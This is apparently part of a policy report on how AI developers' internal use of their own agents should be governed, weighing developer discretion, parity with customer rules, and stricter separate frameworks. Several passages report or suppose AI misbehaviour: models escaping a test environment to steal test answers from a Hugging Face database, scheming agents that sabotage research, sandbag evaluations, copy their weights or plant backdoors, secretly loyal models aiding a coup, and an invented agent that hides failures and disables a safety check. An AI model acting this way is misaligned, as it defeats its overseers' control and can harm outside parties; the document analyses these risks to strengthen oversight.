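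Yegge was paraphrasing an order from about nine years earlier, so his wording is approximate. He reported that once every team could call every other team's service, a colleague's faulty program could overwhelm a service as an outside attack might. Teams therefore had to set quotas and limits for internal users too. Tracing a fault also became harder, because one request might pass through many services. Companies whose agents call one another face both problems.

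Amazon's rule governed how teams got data but not what they did with it. A retail team that got seller records through the approved interface could follow the rule and still gain the advantage that later worried the European Commission.

Britain's telephone network is the most complete example of parity. BT owned the copper lines into most homes, and its retail arm competed with companies that had to rent those lines. Rivals complained of slow orders and poor service. In September 2005, to avoid a wider competition investigation, BT gave legally binding undertakings to the regulator, Ofcom. It moved the lines and the engineers who maintained them into a new division, Openreach, and agreed to supply a range of products under "equivalence of inputs".

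Equivalence of inputs required BT's retail arm to buy the same product as its rivals, at the same price and by the same process. The undertakings also required the same timescales, service levels and commercial information. They allowed trivial differences and some listed exceptions, such as credit checks and security.

Suppose one household orders broadband from BT and its neighbour orders from a rival. Both companies check the line in the same records, place orders through the same system and report faults in the same way. Openreach offers them engineer appointments from the same diary and charges them the same connection fee and monthly rent. A weaker rule, usually called equivalence of outputs, would let BT's retail arm keep its own ordering system as long as rivals got comparable results. Someone would then have to measure the results of both systems and argue about whether they were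 comparable. A single system leaves less to compare, and when it breaks, BT's retail arm suffers too and has a reason to press for repairs.

However, paying Openreach the same price does not put the same pressure on BT and its rivals. Suppose a line costs Openreach £6 a month to provide, Openreach rents it out at £8, and a retailer has £5 of other costs. If BT sells broadband at £12, a rival with the same costs that matches this price loses £1 a month on each customer. BT's retail arm also loses £1, but Openreach earns £2 on the line, so BT as a whole makes £1. BT could therefore charge £12 indefinitely, but its rival could not. This is why equal treatment also needed limits on prices, which Ofcom set separately for important products.

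BT had to rebuild many of its systems because it had designed them for its own staff. It also set up an Equality of Access Board, with a majority of independent members, to monitor compliance. Disputes continued, and in 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it owed other providers for delays in installing high-speed business lines. That year BT also agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company within the group.

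### Fairness to rivals and safety for third parties

All of these rules except those on cross-check mainly protect businesses from unfair treatment by a platform they depend on. Disputes over AI developers cutting off rivals' access to their models belong to the same tradition. Most proposals on internal deployment are instead meant to protect third parties, such as the public or other companies, from harm that an internal agent might do or help someone do.

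A parity rule meant to ensure fairness is satisfied when the platform owner has no advantage over outsiders, whether the owner gives outsiders more or its own teams less. Parity protects safety only if the shared standard is safe enough. Suppose a developer sold every customer a helpful-only model, which complies with harmful requests. The developer would satisfy the parity rule because its staff would no longer have privileged access, but the danger to the public would be much greater.

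Unequal treatment can also be safer, for example when only an isolated tester gets the helpful-only model. An internal agent that can change training code may also need limits that would make no sense for a customer's agent. Competition law offers little guidance on such limits, because no customer is asking for permission to change training code.

Enforcement would also differ. Sun knew that Microsoft had refused it the specifications, and BT's rivals could see how long their orders took, so they had evidence for a complaint as well as a commercial reason to make one. Someone whose data an internal AI agent leaked might never find out, and could not compare the developer's controls with anyone else's. A safety rule therefore has to rely more on records and inspection. What happened to the Commission's trustee in the Microsoft case suggests that legislators should write the inspector's powers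 and source of funding into the law.

The conditions that usually trigger competition law are also a poor fit for governing internal AI agents. The European Microsoft case depended on dominance in a defined market and on information that rivals could not do without. An AI developer with several strong competitors might not meet those conditions and still run a dangerous internal agent. A safety rule would have to depend on what the model can do and what it can access.

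Some of these methods are still useful. The DMA and the Microsoft judgment both compare how the owner treats others with how it treats itself, and both allow security exceptions that the owner has to justify. An AI developer could likewise have to apply the same monitoring and logging to its own agents as to customers' agents, and explain each departure. BT's experience suggests that engineers who depended on the shared system would notice when it failed. But they would also notice when it slowed them down, and they could weaken it for everyone.

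AI developers could apply Microsoft's test for outside licensees to their own teams. Before receiving a helpful-only model or an agent with unusual permissions, a team would have to show a real need and a clean record, and let someone outside the team test what it had built. The American court designed these conditions to keep dangerous information from untrustworthy outsiders, and never applied them to Microsoft's own programmers.

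## The case for leaving internal use to the developer

Many companies and lawmakers would leave internal use to the developer's judgement because a model that is never sold doesn't reach customers. Few of them oppose all rules, and they think governments should regulate the models a developer releases, or what people do with them.

### Who holds this view

In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety protocols before training began. It would also have banned them from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, told senators that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". NetChoice, the R Street Institute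 and TechFreedom later joined it in asking for a veto (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" and set strict standards for even basic functions if a large model performed them. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made a similar argument against SB 53, the narrower bill that became California's frontier AI law. It wanted rules aimed at high-risk uses, and pointed out that the same model might support a hospital or suggest a recipe.

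Taken literally, the principle of regulating AI by its use would cover much internal use. A developer that lets an agent launch training runs is using it for something riskier than suggesting recipes. Regulating by use is meant to match the rules to the risk, so it gives no reason to exempt a use because the developer is the user. Newsom himself wrote that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

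In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) thinks governments can feasibly regulate how AI is applied within a country, but he sees structural obstacles to regulating the development of ever more capable systems worldwide. Internal agents belong to both categories, because a developer applies them to development. Even if a government cannot stop research abroad, it can require a company on its own territory to keep records of what its agents do.

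The current US administration prefers voluntary measures. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most capable models before release. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House shortened the examination period from 90 days to 30 after industry objected, and that the order requires no approval before release. Tam's *United States*, a legal summary from November 2026, also lists the White House Accord on Super Intelligence among the voluntary safeguards the administration favours.

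This restraint has limits, because in the same month the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider such interventions less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. A developer that escapes legislation may therefore still face orders it could not have predicted. Congress may also change course. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted a report that Representative Lori Trahan was revising a federal bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

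Writers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, disagree about how much discretion developers should have. Howell's *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) comes closest to supporting full discretion, arguing that AI leaders should "look within for solutions" and not pass the problem to politicians. Her later and more moderate article, *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026), argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. Her colleague John Bailey does not share her support for discretion: AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

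### Why laws exempt research

A research exemption excludes research, testing or development from a law. The usual reasoning is that an experiment in a closed laboratory can hurt the people working there, but the public encounters the result only if someone releases it. Researchers also cannot say much about the risks of something they have not finished making. Many experiments lead to no product, so assessing every one would often take effort without protecting anyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related argument, that regulating use gives developers "the freedom to experiment" without licences and technical standards, but adds that regulating use can be as onerous as regulating models.

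An exemption can also help safety work. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation did not count as deploying it. Without such a clause, inviting outside testers could trigger the duties meant for a product launch, and developers might invite fewer testers.

The weak point in this case is the assumption that any harm from internal use will stay inside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* compares ordinary product testing to General Motors letting its staff crash overpowered trucks in a closed arena. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested to Transformer that an AI model is more like a new aircraft that falls on bystanders during a test flight. He was commenting on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models without their usual guardrails escaped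 an isolated test environment. They broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test.

The experts whom Newsom convened after his veto did not think that work inside a company should escape oversight. They wrote that policies on internal deployment "are common for high-risk emerging technologies" (quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis). Their view is compatible with a research exemption that depends on how well a developer contains the work. Such an exemption would cover a model on a machine with no network connection, but not an agent that writes code for the live service, even if its purpose was research.

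### Known users and the developer's own losses

A developer has usually checked its employees' backgrounds and can dismiss them, while it may know very little about its customers. On this argument, employees need less screening and fewer restrictions than customers do.

That is reasonable for screening, since checking the same person twice adds little. But Twitter also knew who its employees were in 2020, and attackers used those employees' credentials to take over accounts. Transformer warns that a malicious insider could give a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a foreign government. The threat of dismissal deters people only if the company can find out what they did, and it does not deter agents.

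A second argument is that developers have a strong reason to supervise their agents, because an agent that corrupts training data or crashes a cluster wastes their time and money. Developers also understand their own systems better than a regulator would. This is a good argument against detailed rules on how a company protects its own property, such as how often it must back up its code.

Harm to third parties is different because others bear most of the cost. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million a year and prevents, on average, $6 million of damage to the developer and $20 million of damage to others. Its benefits exceed its cost by $16 million. But a developer that considers only its own losses would not buy it, because it would spend $4 million more than it saved.

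Liability could correct this. If victims recovered more than a fifth of their losses in court, the same developer would save money by installing the monitor. But victims first have to learn what happened and who was responsible, and developers don't always volunteer this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, discusses two incidents in 2026. One involved RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first and has not said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain this. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

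Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that spends more on protecting outsiders may fall behind one that doesn't, even if both would accept a rule requiring everyone to spend more. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it supported SB 53, writing that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Self-interest is therefore a reason to give developers latitude over risks to themselves, but not a reason to have no rules on risks to everyone else.

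### Testing, and the line between development and use

Dangerous-capability testing is a better reason for treating staff and customers differently. Testers need helpful-only models to find out what a thief could do with a stolen model after removing its refusals.

Still, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's database were taking this kind of test. Testers therefore need an exemption only from rules on refusals, and the limits on what their models can access should be tighter than usual.

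Defenders of discretion can also argue that no clear line separates development from use. Engineers test a coding agent by giving it real code to write, then use what they learn to improve it. A company could describe almost anything as development if a law covered only use, but a law covering both would require regulators to supervise experiments. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised a similar difficulty with SB 53's whistleblower protections, arguing that researchers working in novel contexts may disagree about which actions count as a risk.

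A rule can avoid relying on this blurred line by attaching duties to an agent's permissions. A company can check in its own systems whether an agent is allowed to change the live codebase, reach the internet or launch a training run, whatever the company calls the work. Some cases would still be unclear, such as an agent that can write to a copy of the codebase that engineers later merge into the live one. Those cases would justify a narrow rule with examples, and perhaps a light one while regulators learn, but they would hardly justify having no rule.

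### Trade secrets and security

An informative report on internal agents might describe research methods that competitors could copy and weaknesses in the company's controls that attackers could exploit. The Business Software Alliance made a similar security argument against requiring developers to publish their safety protocols, which it said could become "a roadmap for bad actors to exploit".

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They could have redacted trade secrets and security details if they described and justified each redaction as far as possible and kept the full text for five years. Transformer reports "fierce opposition from companies" but does not name them. By September, the bill required developers only to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency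 Services.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies still objected. They called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that if criminals or foreign governments obtained the information, the requirement "could unintentionally make us less safe". They quoted Newsom's experts in support, but the passage says developers can safely publish general details about risks and should take care with specific vulnerabilities. It does not warn against giving a government office a confidential summary. The bill also exempted the summaries from public records requests and restricted them to officials with a specific need to see them.

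The fair concern that information could be stolen from a government office would justify keeping the most sensitive details on the developer's premises, where an inspector could read them. Redaction is a worse compromise because a company can remove the evidence readers most need, as METR's review of Anthropic showed. None of this justifies withholding basic facts, such as how many serious incidents a company had and whether any affected outsiders.

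The Business Software Alliance also objected to independent audits, because auditors would see confidential information and had no settled standards to apply. It preferred self-assessment by companies. The legislature dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030. The lack of standards was a reason to delay audits, but self-assessment cannot replace them where the company gains from a favourable result.

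Its complaint about incident reports was more persuasive. Under the version it criticised, a company would have had to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, even if she changed nothing. Too many such reports could bury the serious ones. The legislature responded by covering unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury. This narrowed the rule much more than the example required, because it also excludes thefts of weights that have not yet hurt anyone.

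### Release as the moment to regulate

Release is more practical to regulate than internal use because it happens on a known date, involves a finished model and exposes the public to it. Internal use may begin with a single engineer and spread gradually, with no sign visible to outsiders. An unenforceable rule might burden only honest companies. The federal framework therefore counts its 30 days back from release.

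Rules are easiest to enforce when a model is released, but a model can be dangerous before then. The public had no access to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's database. Strict rules that cover only release could also encourage a developer to keep its most capable model in-house and use it there, where the rules wouldn't apply.

A law can create its own event, for example by requiring notice before a developer first lets an agent launch training runs. Officials would not see a developer break this rule, just as tax officials do not see most of the payments they tax, so they would have to rely on records, inspections and employees who report violations. This takes more work than checking a product launch, which is a good reason to keep the list of events short.

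### Dean Ball's lighter version

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, defends a more moderate position. He told Transformer that problems with internal models will matter more as capabilities improve, and that the solution is "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency". He held similar views before he joined the company. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that leaving AI alone is unlikely to work, but that a licensing body would face too wide a range of risks and hold too much power. He proposes that private organisations verify developers' safety claims.

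*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the fullest version of the idea. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

The reward for certification, protection from claims about customers' misuse, is poorly suited to internal agents. It is valuable to a company with millions of customers, but it doesn't protect a developer whose own agent breaks into another company. A certifier could give developers an indirect reason to improve their internal controls by insisting on examining them before granting the certificate. But a developer that kept its best model in-house and sold little would have almost no reason to apply.

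Optional transparency has the same problem. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate. Ball's objection to licensing applies less to such a duty, because an official who checks whether a few companies monitor their agents and report break-ins does not have to judge every risk of a general-purpose technology or decide who may build it.

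## The case for holding internal use to the same rules as customers

Supporters of parity think that if a developer has to test a model, restrict it and log its use once customers have it, the developer should do the same when its own staff and agents start using it. Some supporters mainly want to prevent accidents and theft. Others worry about what a few insiders could do with a model that nobody else has, so they favor somewhat different rules.

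### Harm before release

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* is an early statement of the safety argument. At the time, many developers' safety policies focused on testing models before public release, as did METR's own earlier work. METR accepts that such tests make sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. But a powerful AI model can endanger other people while its developer is only using it internally, or even just storing it.

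During internal use, someone could steal a model's weights, or an employee could misuse the model. Agents could also pursue goals that nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers. Testing a model after months of internal use cannot prevent harm during those months. METR therefore wants developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities "before widespread internal usage". A small team would still have to use the model to test it, but testing would come before the developer gives everyone else at the company access.

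Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, likewise holds that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. *Under the Radar* (2026), from the conservative America First Policy Institute, applies the argument to national security. It estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Companies need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run, and their employees use it in the meantime.

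The institute objects that the federal testing framework of June 2026 applies only to models that a company plans to release. The government therefore knows little about a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. The simplest remedy the institute proposes is to extend the voluntary tests to internal models. It also suggests requiring companies to give agencies access to those models, or having companies report regularly on what their best internal models can do.

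Under any of these options, the duty would begin when a system matched or beat the company's best existing model on the government's classified benchmark, even if engineers were still building it. This avoids arguments about whether a model is finished. But a model that keeps improving during training could pass that threshold every week, so a practical rule would also need to specify how large an improvement requires a new report.

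Testing models earlier would still leave much of METR's concern unaddressed. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it from sale, but thieves can steal the weights for as long as they exist. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they build anything more powerful. Tests of what a model could help a criminal do also reveal little about whether an agent will sabotage its developer's work.

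The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports METR's claim that a model can do harm before release. But the OpenAI models involved escaped during a capability test, so requiring that test before internal use, as proposed, would not have stopped them, though better containment might have.

### Power in a few people's hands

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) bases the argument on the risk that a few people could use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and their ability to refuse limits what the dictator can do. Advanced AI could replace many of them with systems that obey one person. A company's leader could also build models that are secretly loyal to her and have them pass that loyalty on to their successors. A few executives could also keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design and political strategy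 to themselves, perhaps claiming that security required it.

Davidson and colleagues' argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in these fields, a level they considered far beyond the systems of April 2025. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so their case rests on reasoning about capabilities and incentives. Smaller abuses of privileged access are easier to document. An Uber executive reportedly suggested researching the private lives of critical journalists, and Facebook cut off Vine's access to data on the day Vine launched. An insider could use an unrestricted model to attack a rival or critic long before being able to threaten a state.

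Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse to help anyone get around the developer's security or insert a secret loyalty. An insider could avoid these refusals by using a helpful-only model, so they also propose restricting access to such models. Staff might reach them only through an interface that logs and monitors every use, or only with several people's permission. A more thorough solution is to make a helpful-only model for a particular evaluation, and perhaps delete it afterwards, instead of keeping a general one.

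These controls have to work against the most senior executives, who may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them. Davidson and colleagues also recommend dividing development between teams, so that the people who write the rules for a model's behaviour do not also train it. Several people should review all the code, and outside evaluators should examine a model before the developer deploys it internally.

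A chief executive could remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but they expect that some leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose. An unrestricted model might even be the first to suggest the idea, by pointing out that a coup would serve the leader's goals and drafting a deniable plan. This is a good reason to limit casual access, but such limits offer less protection against a determined executive who can dismiss whoever has to approve her request. At least one approver should therefore be someone she can't dismiss, such as an outside assessor.

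Concern about power can also justify giving outsiders more access, even though concern about safety often weighs against it. If a model is very good at hacking, restricting it to ten people reduces the risk of theft or careless use but gives those ten people an advantage over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues would vary access by capability. They would usually share strategic planning capabilities widely, give hacking tools first to those who secure critical systems, and keep military capabilities from wide release while having several government bodies oversee them. They would therefore sometimes achieve parity by giving outsiders more access instead of giving staff less.

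### Users and safeguards

The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic briefly applied the same rule to staff and customers. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company reportedly had as little as an hour and a half to act. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone.

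An employer can find out its staff's nationalities much more easily than its customers', so the same wording placed very different demands on Anthropic in the two cases. The order also named particular models. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and was not subject to the controls. A rule that names models will usually miss the newest internal one, so it should refer to capabilities instead.

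The institute wants tighter control of insiders partly because many researchers at AI companies are foreign nationals, whom it considers an espionage risk. But nationality is a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a model, and checking it would do nothing about American executives, who could also abuse their access. A better rule would require the developer to know who each user is and why that person needs the model. Developers already know who their staff are, but they may not have asked why each of them needs access.

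Developers can more easily apply customer safeguards to their own staff, as long as staff can get exceptions. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra restrictions. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, when a customer's request seems to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or using the model's answers to train a copy, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Most engineers could do without help on pathogens, but a biosecurity tester limited to Fable would learn about Fable rather than Mythos. The America First Policy Institute also lists AI research among the areas where Fable is less capable than Mythos, so the same restrictions could deprive Anthropic's researchers of help with their main work.

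A sensible form of parity would apply the same safeguards to staff as to customers by default, and let staff remove a particular safeguard for a stated task. The developer would have to justify each exception, but the rules could still allow for the differences between its researchers' work and its customers'.

### What the agent may reach

Applying customer rules to internal use gives almost no guidance on what an internal agent may access. A customer's agent never touches the code that trains the next model, so the developer has no customer rule on training code to copy. Customers generally decide which of their own files and tools to connect to an agent. A developer following the same rule would decide which of its own systems to connect, just as it does under full discretion.

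Equivalence of inputs worked at BT because its retail arm and its rivals ordered the same lines. Nobody outside an AI company orders training runs on its cluster, so legislators who want a human to approve a run before an agent launches it have to write that rule specifically for internal use.

Liability law could treat internal and customer use alike without a list of permissions, because a court would look at the damage the agent did. Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He used the Hugging Face break-in as an example, although no customer was operating the agents involved. Product liability usually concerns things a company has sold, so such a law would have to explicitly cover agents that developers use themselves.

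The Carnegie Endowment suggests regulating the company rather than the individual model or use. American law often takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A duty to manage risks across the whole company would cover internal agents from the start. Similarly, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits of all frontier developers, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But an auditor would still need a standard for judging whether an agent has too much access, and the customer rules don't provide one.

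### Records and reports

The case for holding internal use to the same rules is clearest for logging. Developers already log customers' use, so they have much of the necessary technology, and employees have a weaker claim to privacy when using their employer's model than most customers do. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler proposes that companies should, at a minimum, log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of problems such as an agent scheming against its developer, and follow up on what they find.

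The same logs may need different analysis. Davidson and colleagues want reviewers to see each user's role and duties, because a request that is normal for a security engineer might be suspicious from someone in marketing. They also want reviewers to look for patterns over many sessions, because one conversation might not show, for example, whether an insider who finds software weaknesses intends to repair or exploit them. Reviewing logs afterwards works best when an abuser needs many answers from the model, and is of little use when one action is enough to cause the harm.

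Developers have some reasons to resist logging everything their agents do. It takes work, and a court could order a company to hand over records that count against it. People also can't read all the logs. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in September 2026 that agents now do so much so quickly that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI to monitor AI. Complete logs would still let investigators reconstruct an incident after someone noticed it.

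Even if developers had the same reporting duties for internal and released models, the public would know less about internal use, because outsiders can observe a released model. Stix and colleagues note that the public learns about a released model's capabilities at or soon after launch, while it is unclear whether internal models get the same assessment. A developer could publish a similar account of a model's capabilities when it first deploys the model internally, leaving out details that would help attackers. METR would also allow some delay in publishing, just as people who discover a software flaw may wait before announcing it.

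Outsiders would still learn little from such an account about what the model does inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets a standard for separate reports on the safeguards for internal use and any remaining risks. The America First Policy Institute would also have companies report how much computing power they devote to undisclosed models. These requirements go beyond parity, but they are meant to help outsiders understand internal use about as well as they understand customer use.

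### Would identical rules stop safety testing?

Parity rules could include an exception for testers who need helpful-only models. Without one, the rules would prevent testers from using these models, as critics of parity say. A licence could permit a named team to use such a model for a particular kind of test, on isolated machines and until a fixed date. The team would keep full logs and delete the model afterwards unless it could justify keeping it. Developers already give some vetted outsiders access to less restricted models, so an internal tester could face the same conditions as an outside one.

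Ball's objections to a general licensing body, such as political pressure from both the industry and its opponents, are weaker here. An official would have to judge only whether a test needs a model without refusals and whether the developer can contain that model. Requiring a licence for every experiment could still delay urgent work, so it would be better to license a team for several months and inspect its records.

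Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, is a harder problem. Researchers do it routinely, and Davidson and colleagues warn that any fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. An engineer might therefore create a helpful-only model, even by accident, without applying for a licence, and a licensing rule that covered only the official helpful-only model would not prevent this. Davidson and colleagues suggest logging all fine-tuning and automatically testing the resulting models, although they admit that someone might train a model to pass the tests.

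### Would identical rules be too weak?

The opposite objection is that internal agents need stricter rules because they can affect more systems and people. Suppose a customer's agent and an internal agent use the same model, pass the same tests and produce the same logs. The customer's agent introduces a fault into a shop's website, while the internal agent introduces one into the code that trains the next model. The second fault could affect every copy of that model and everyone who uses it, yet the developer would have complied with parity in both cases.

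Supporters can answer that the customer rules are a minimum that a legislature can add to. As a minimum, applying the same rules to internal use helps with testing, default safeguards and logging, where a developer would have to explain why its staff should get less protection than its customers. But the customer rules don't cover changing training code or launching training runs, so on their own they let the developer decide some of an internal agent's most consequential permissions.

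## The case for separate and stricter rules for internal agents

Some researchers want separate and stricter rules for internal use, to cover the permissions that customer rules leave out. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research set out a detailed framework for such rules in 2025.

Proponents of separate rules want them to cover the agent as well as the employee who uses it. Inside a company, an AI system can help an employee with her own questions, take over part of her work, or act as a virtual colleague that makes its own decisions about a project, perhaps in place of a whole team. A virtual colleague decides for itself how to use its permissions, so knowing which employee started it reveals little about what it will do.

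Stix and colleagues are most concerned about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming agent doing AI research could poison training data or build back doors into its successors while appearing safe. It could also deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous capabilities, so the developer could no longer trust the results. The framework would have developers look for such behaviour before they rely on an agent, though it does not assume that current agents scheme.

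### Approval before use in other dangerous industries

Stix and colleagues found that companies in the United States often need official approval just to possess or test a dangerous product, before anyone sells it.

The strictest rules cover pathogens and toxins. Nobody may possess or use the most dangerous ones, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, without registering with the Department of Health and Human Services, even if they don't intend to sell anything. Applicants must submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and the Attorney General assesses whether they pose a security risk.

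Under the rules for new chemicals, a company that makes a small quantity solely for research does not have to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the notice required for commercial manufacture. But it must assess what it knows about the health risks and inform everyone who may come into contact with the substance, including its own employees. The company loses this exemption if it makes more than it reasonably needs for the research or uses any of the substance for another commercial purpose. If it wants to test the chemical with a limited number of potential customers, it must first persuade the EPA that this poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people it will expose.

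Manufacturers need an EPA permit to test an unregistered pesticide, and must supply the results of earlier tests for toxicity and environmental harm. An aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before a test flight. The maker must say how long the experiment will last and where the aircraft will fly, and may not fly it over densely populated areas.

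A similar exemption for AI could require a team to assess the risks and warn colleagues before studying a new model in isolation. Nuclear regulation offers one way to handle the blurred line between research and use. Test reactors face largely the same safety rules as commercial ones, so an operator gains little by calling its reactor experimental.

Stix and colleagues consider pathogens, chemicals and pesticides a closer comparison to AI than aircraft or reactors, because the harm they cause can spread quickly and widely and is hard to reverse. But officials can list dangerous pathogens and limit a chemical by weight, whereas they have no comparable measure for an AI model, and its developer may discover some of its abilities only by using it. A permit for an AI model would therefore depend more heavily on tests that experts are still developing.

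### The five recommendations

In each of these industries, a government agency grants approval. Stix and colleagues instead address their recommendations to AI companies, although they say this reflects the scope of their report and not a view that companies should always be in charge. Their framework relies on tripwires, which are thresholds that a company sets in advance, and the company has to add protections only when a model crosses one. They expect any single measure to miss some problems, so they recommend several that overlap.

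They first recommend extending companies' safety frameworks to internal use. A company would test a model before staff began using it, checking at least for scheming and whether the model could evade the company's controls if it tried. Outside experts would take part. Depending on the results, the company might restrict the model, strengthen its security or decide not to use it internally.

Companies have partly adopted this idea. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already covered significant agents deployed only internally. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks under Californian and EU law, covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that those models get around oversight.

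Under the second recommendation, each company would adopt an internal usage policy stating which employees and which agents may use a model, and for what. Security researchers with clearance might have full access, while sales staff would have little or none. This applies the principle of least privilege to agents as well as employees. Stix and colleagues want permissions to become narrower as models become more capable. Companies will be tempted to broaden them instead, because a more capable agent is useful to more people.

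The third recommendation is to create two bodies to enforce these policies. An Internal Deployment Team, made up of technical and governance staff, would test models and apply restrictions. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would write the usage policy and decide whether the company may use a model at all. It could also review daily use, audit permissions after a near miss and require an outside assessment. Stix and colleagues would prefer independent experts to employees on the board, and suggest that government officials could make up the board once a model's capabilities raised national security concerns.

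Fourth, the company would share information with selected people. AI companies usually publish a system card, a document on a model's capabilities and safety testing, when they release the model. Stix and colleagues want companies to write one before internal use and give it to the staff who will use the model and, where appropriate, to government agencies. The agencies could also receive the test results and the usage policy. The public would get only an outline of the company's safety arrangements, partly because detailed news of one company's progress could push its rivals to hurry. Governments could encourage companies to cooperate by offering them better physical security or access to energy.

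The last recommendation is for companies and governments to plan together for emergencies, building on a safety case for each model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Stix and colleagues would treat any event that invalidates or weakens a claim in the safety case as an incident that triggers the emergency plan. Ideally, a government agency would hold the plan and have authority to investigate the cause of an incident. Employees could also report problems anonymously through a channel run by an independent third party.

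### A request to change training code

Suppose a research team wants to give an agent running on the company's newest model write access to the code that trains the next one. If the company had full discretion, or used rules copied from those for customers, a manager could simply approve the request. Stix and colleagues describe six steps for approving and overseeing a new internal model, and this request would go through all six. The details below are invented.

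The Deployment Team first tests the model and finds that it can work on training code for hours without help, and that in a few trials it hid a failed step from its supervisors. This crosses a tripwire, so the team applies the restrictions the company committed to in advance. The agent's credentials will expire when its task ends, and it will be able to write only a limited amount of critical code without human involvement.

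Next, the team gives the board a report on the tests and restrictions, along with the system card. The board asks for a second round of tests by outside experts, and then allows the company to use the model. The usage policy lets the research team's agents write to a copy of the training code. An engineer must approve each change before it reaches the real code, and no agent may launch a training run. The researchers get less access than they asked for, but enough to do most of their work.

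The Deployment Team turns on write access only at this point. The board sends the system card and the policy to the researchers and to a government agency. The researchers therefore know that the model has concealed failures before, and can look for this when they review its changes.

The last step, oversight, continues for as long as the company uses the model. Two months later, an engineer finds that one of the agent's approved changes switched off a safety check. The safety case had assumed that reviewers would catch such changes. The company withdraws the agents' write access. The emergency plan determines what the company must do next and what the agency may investigate.

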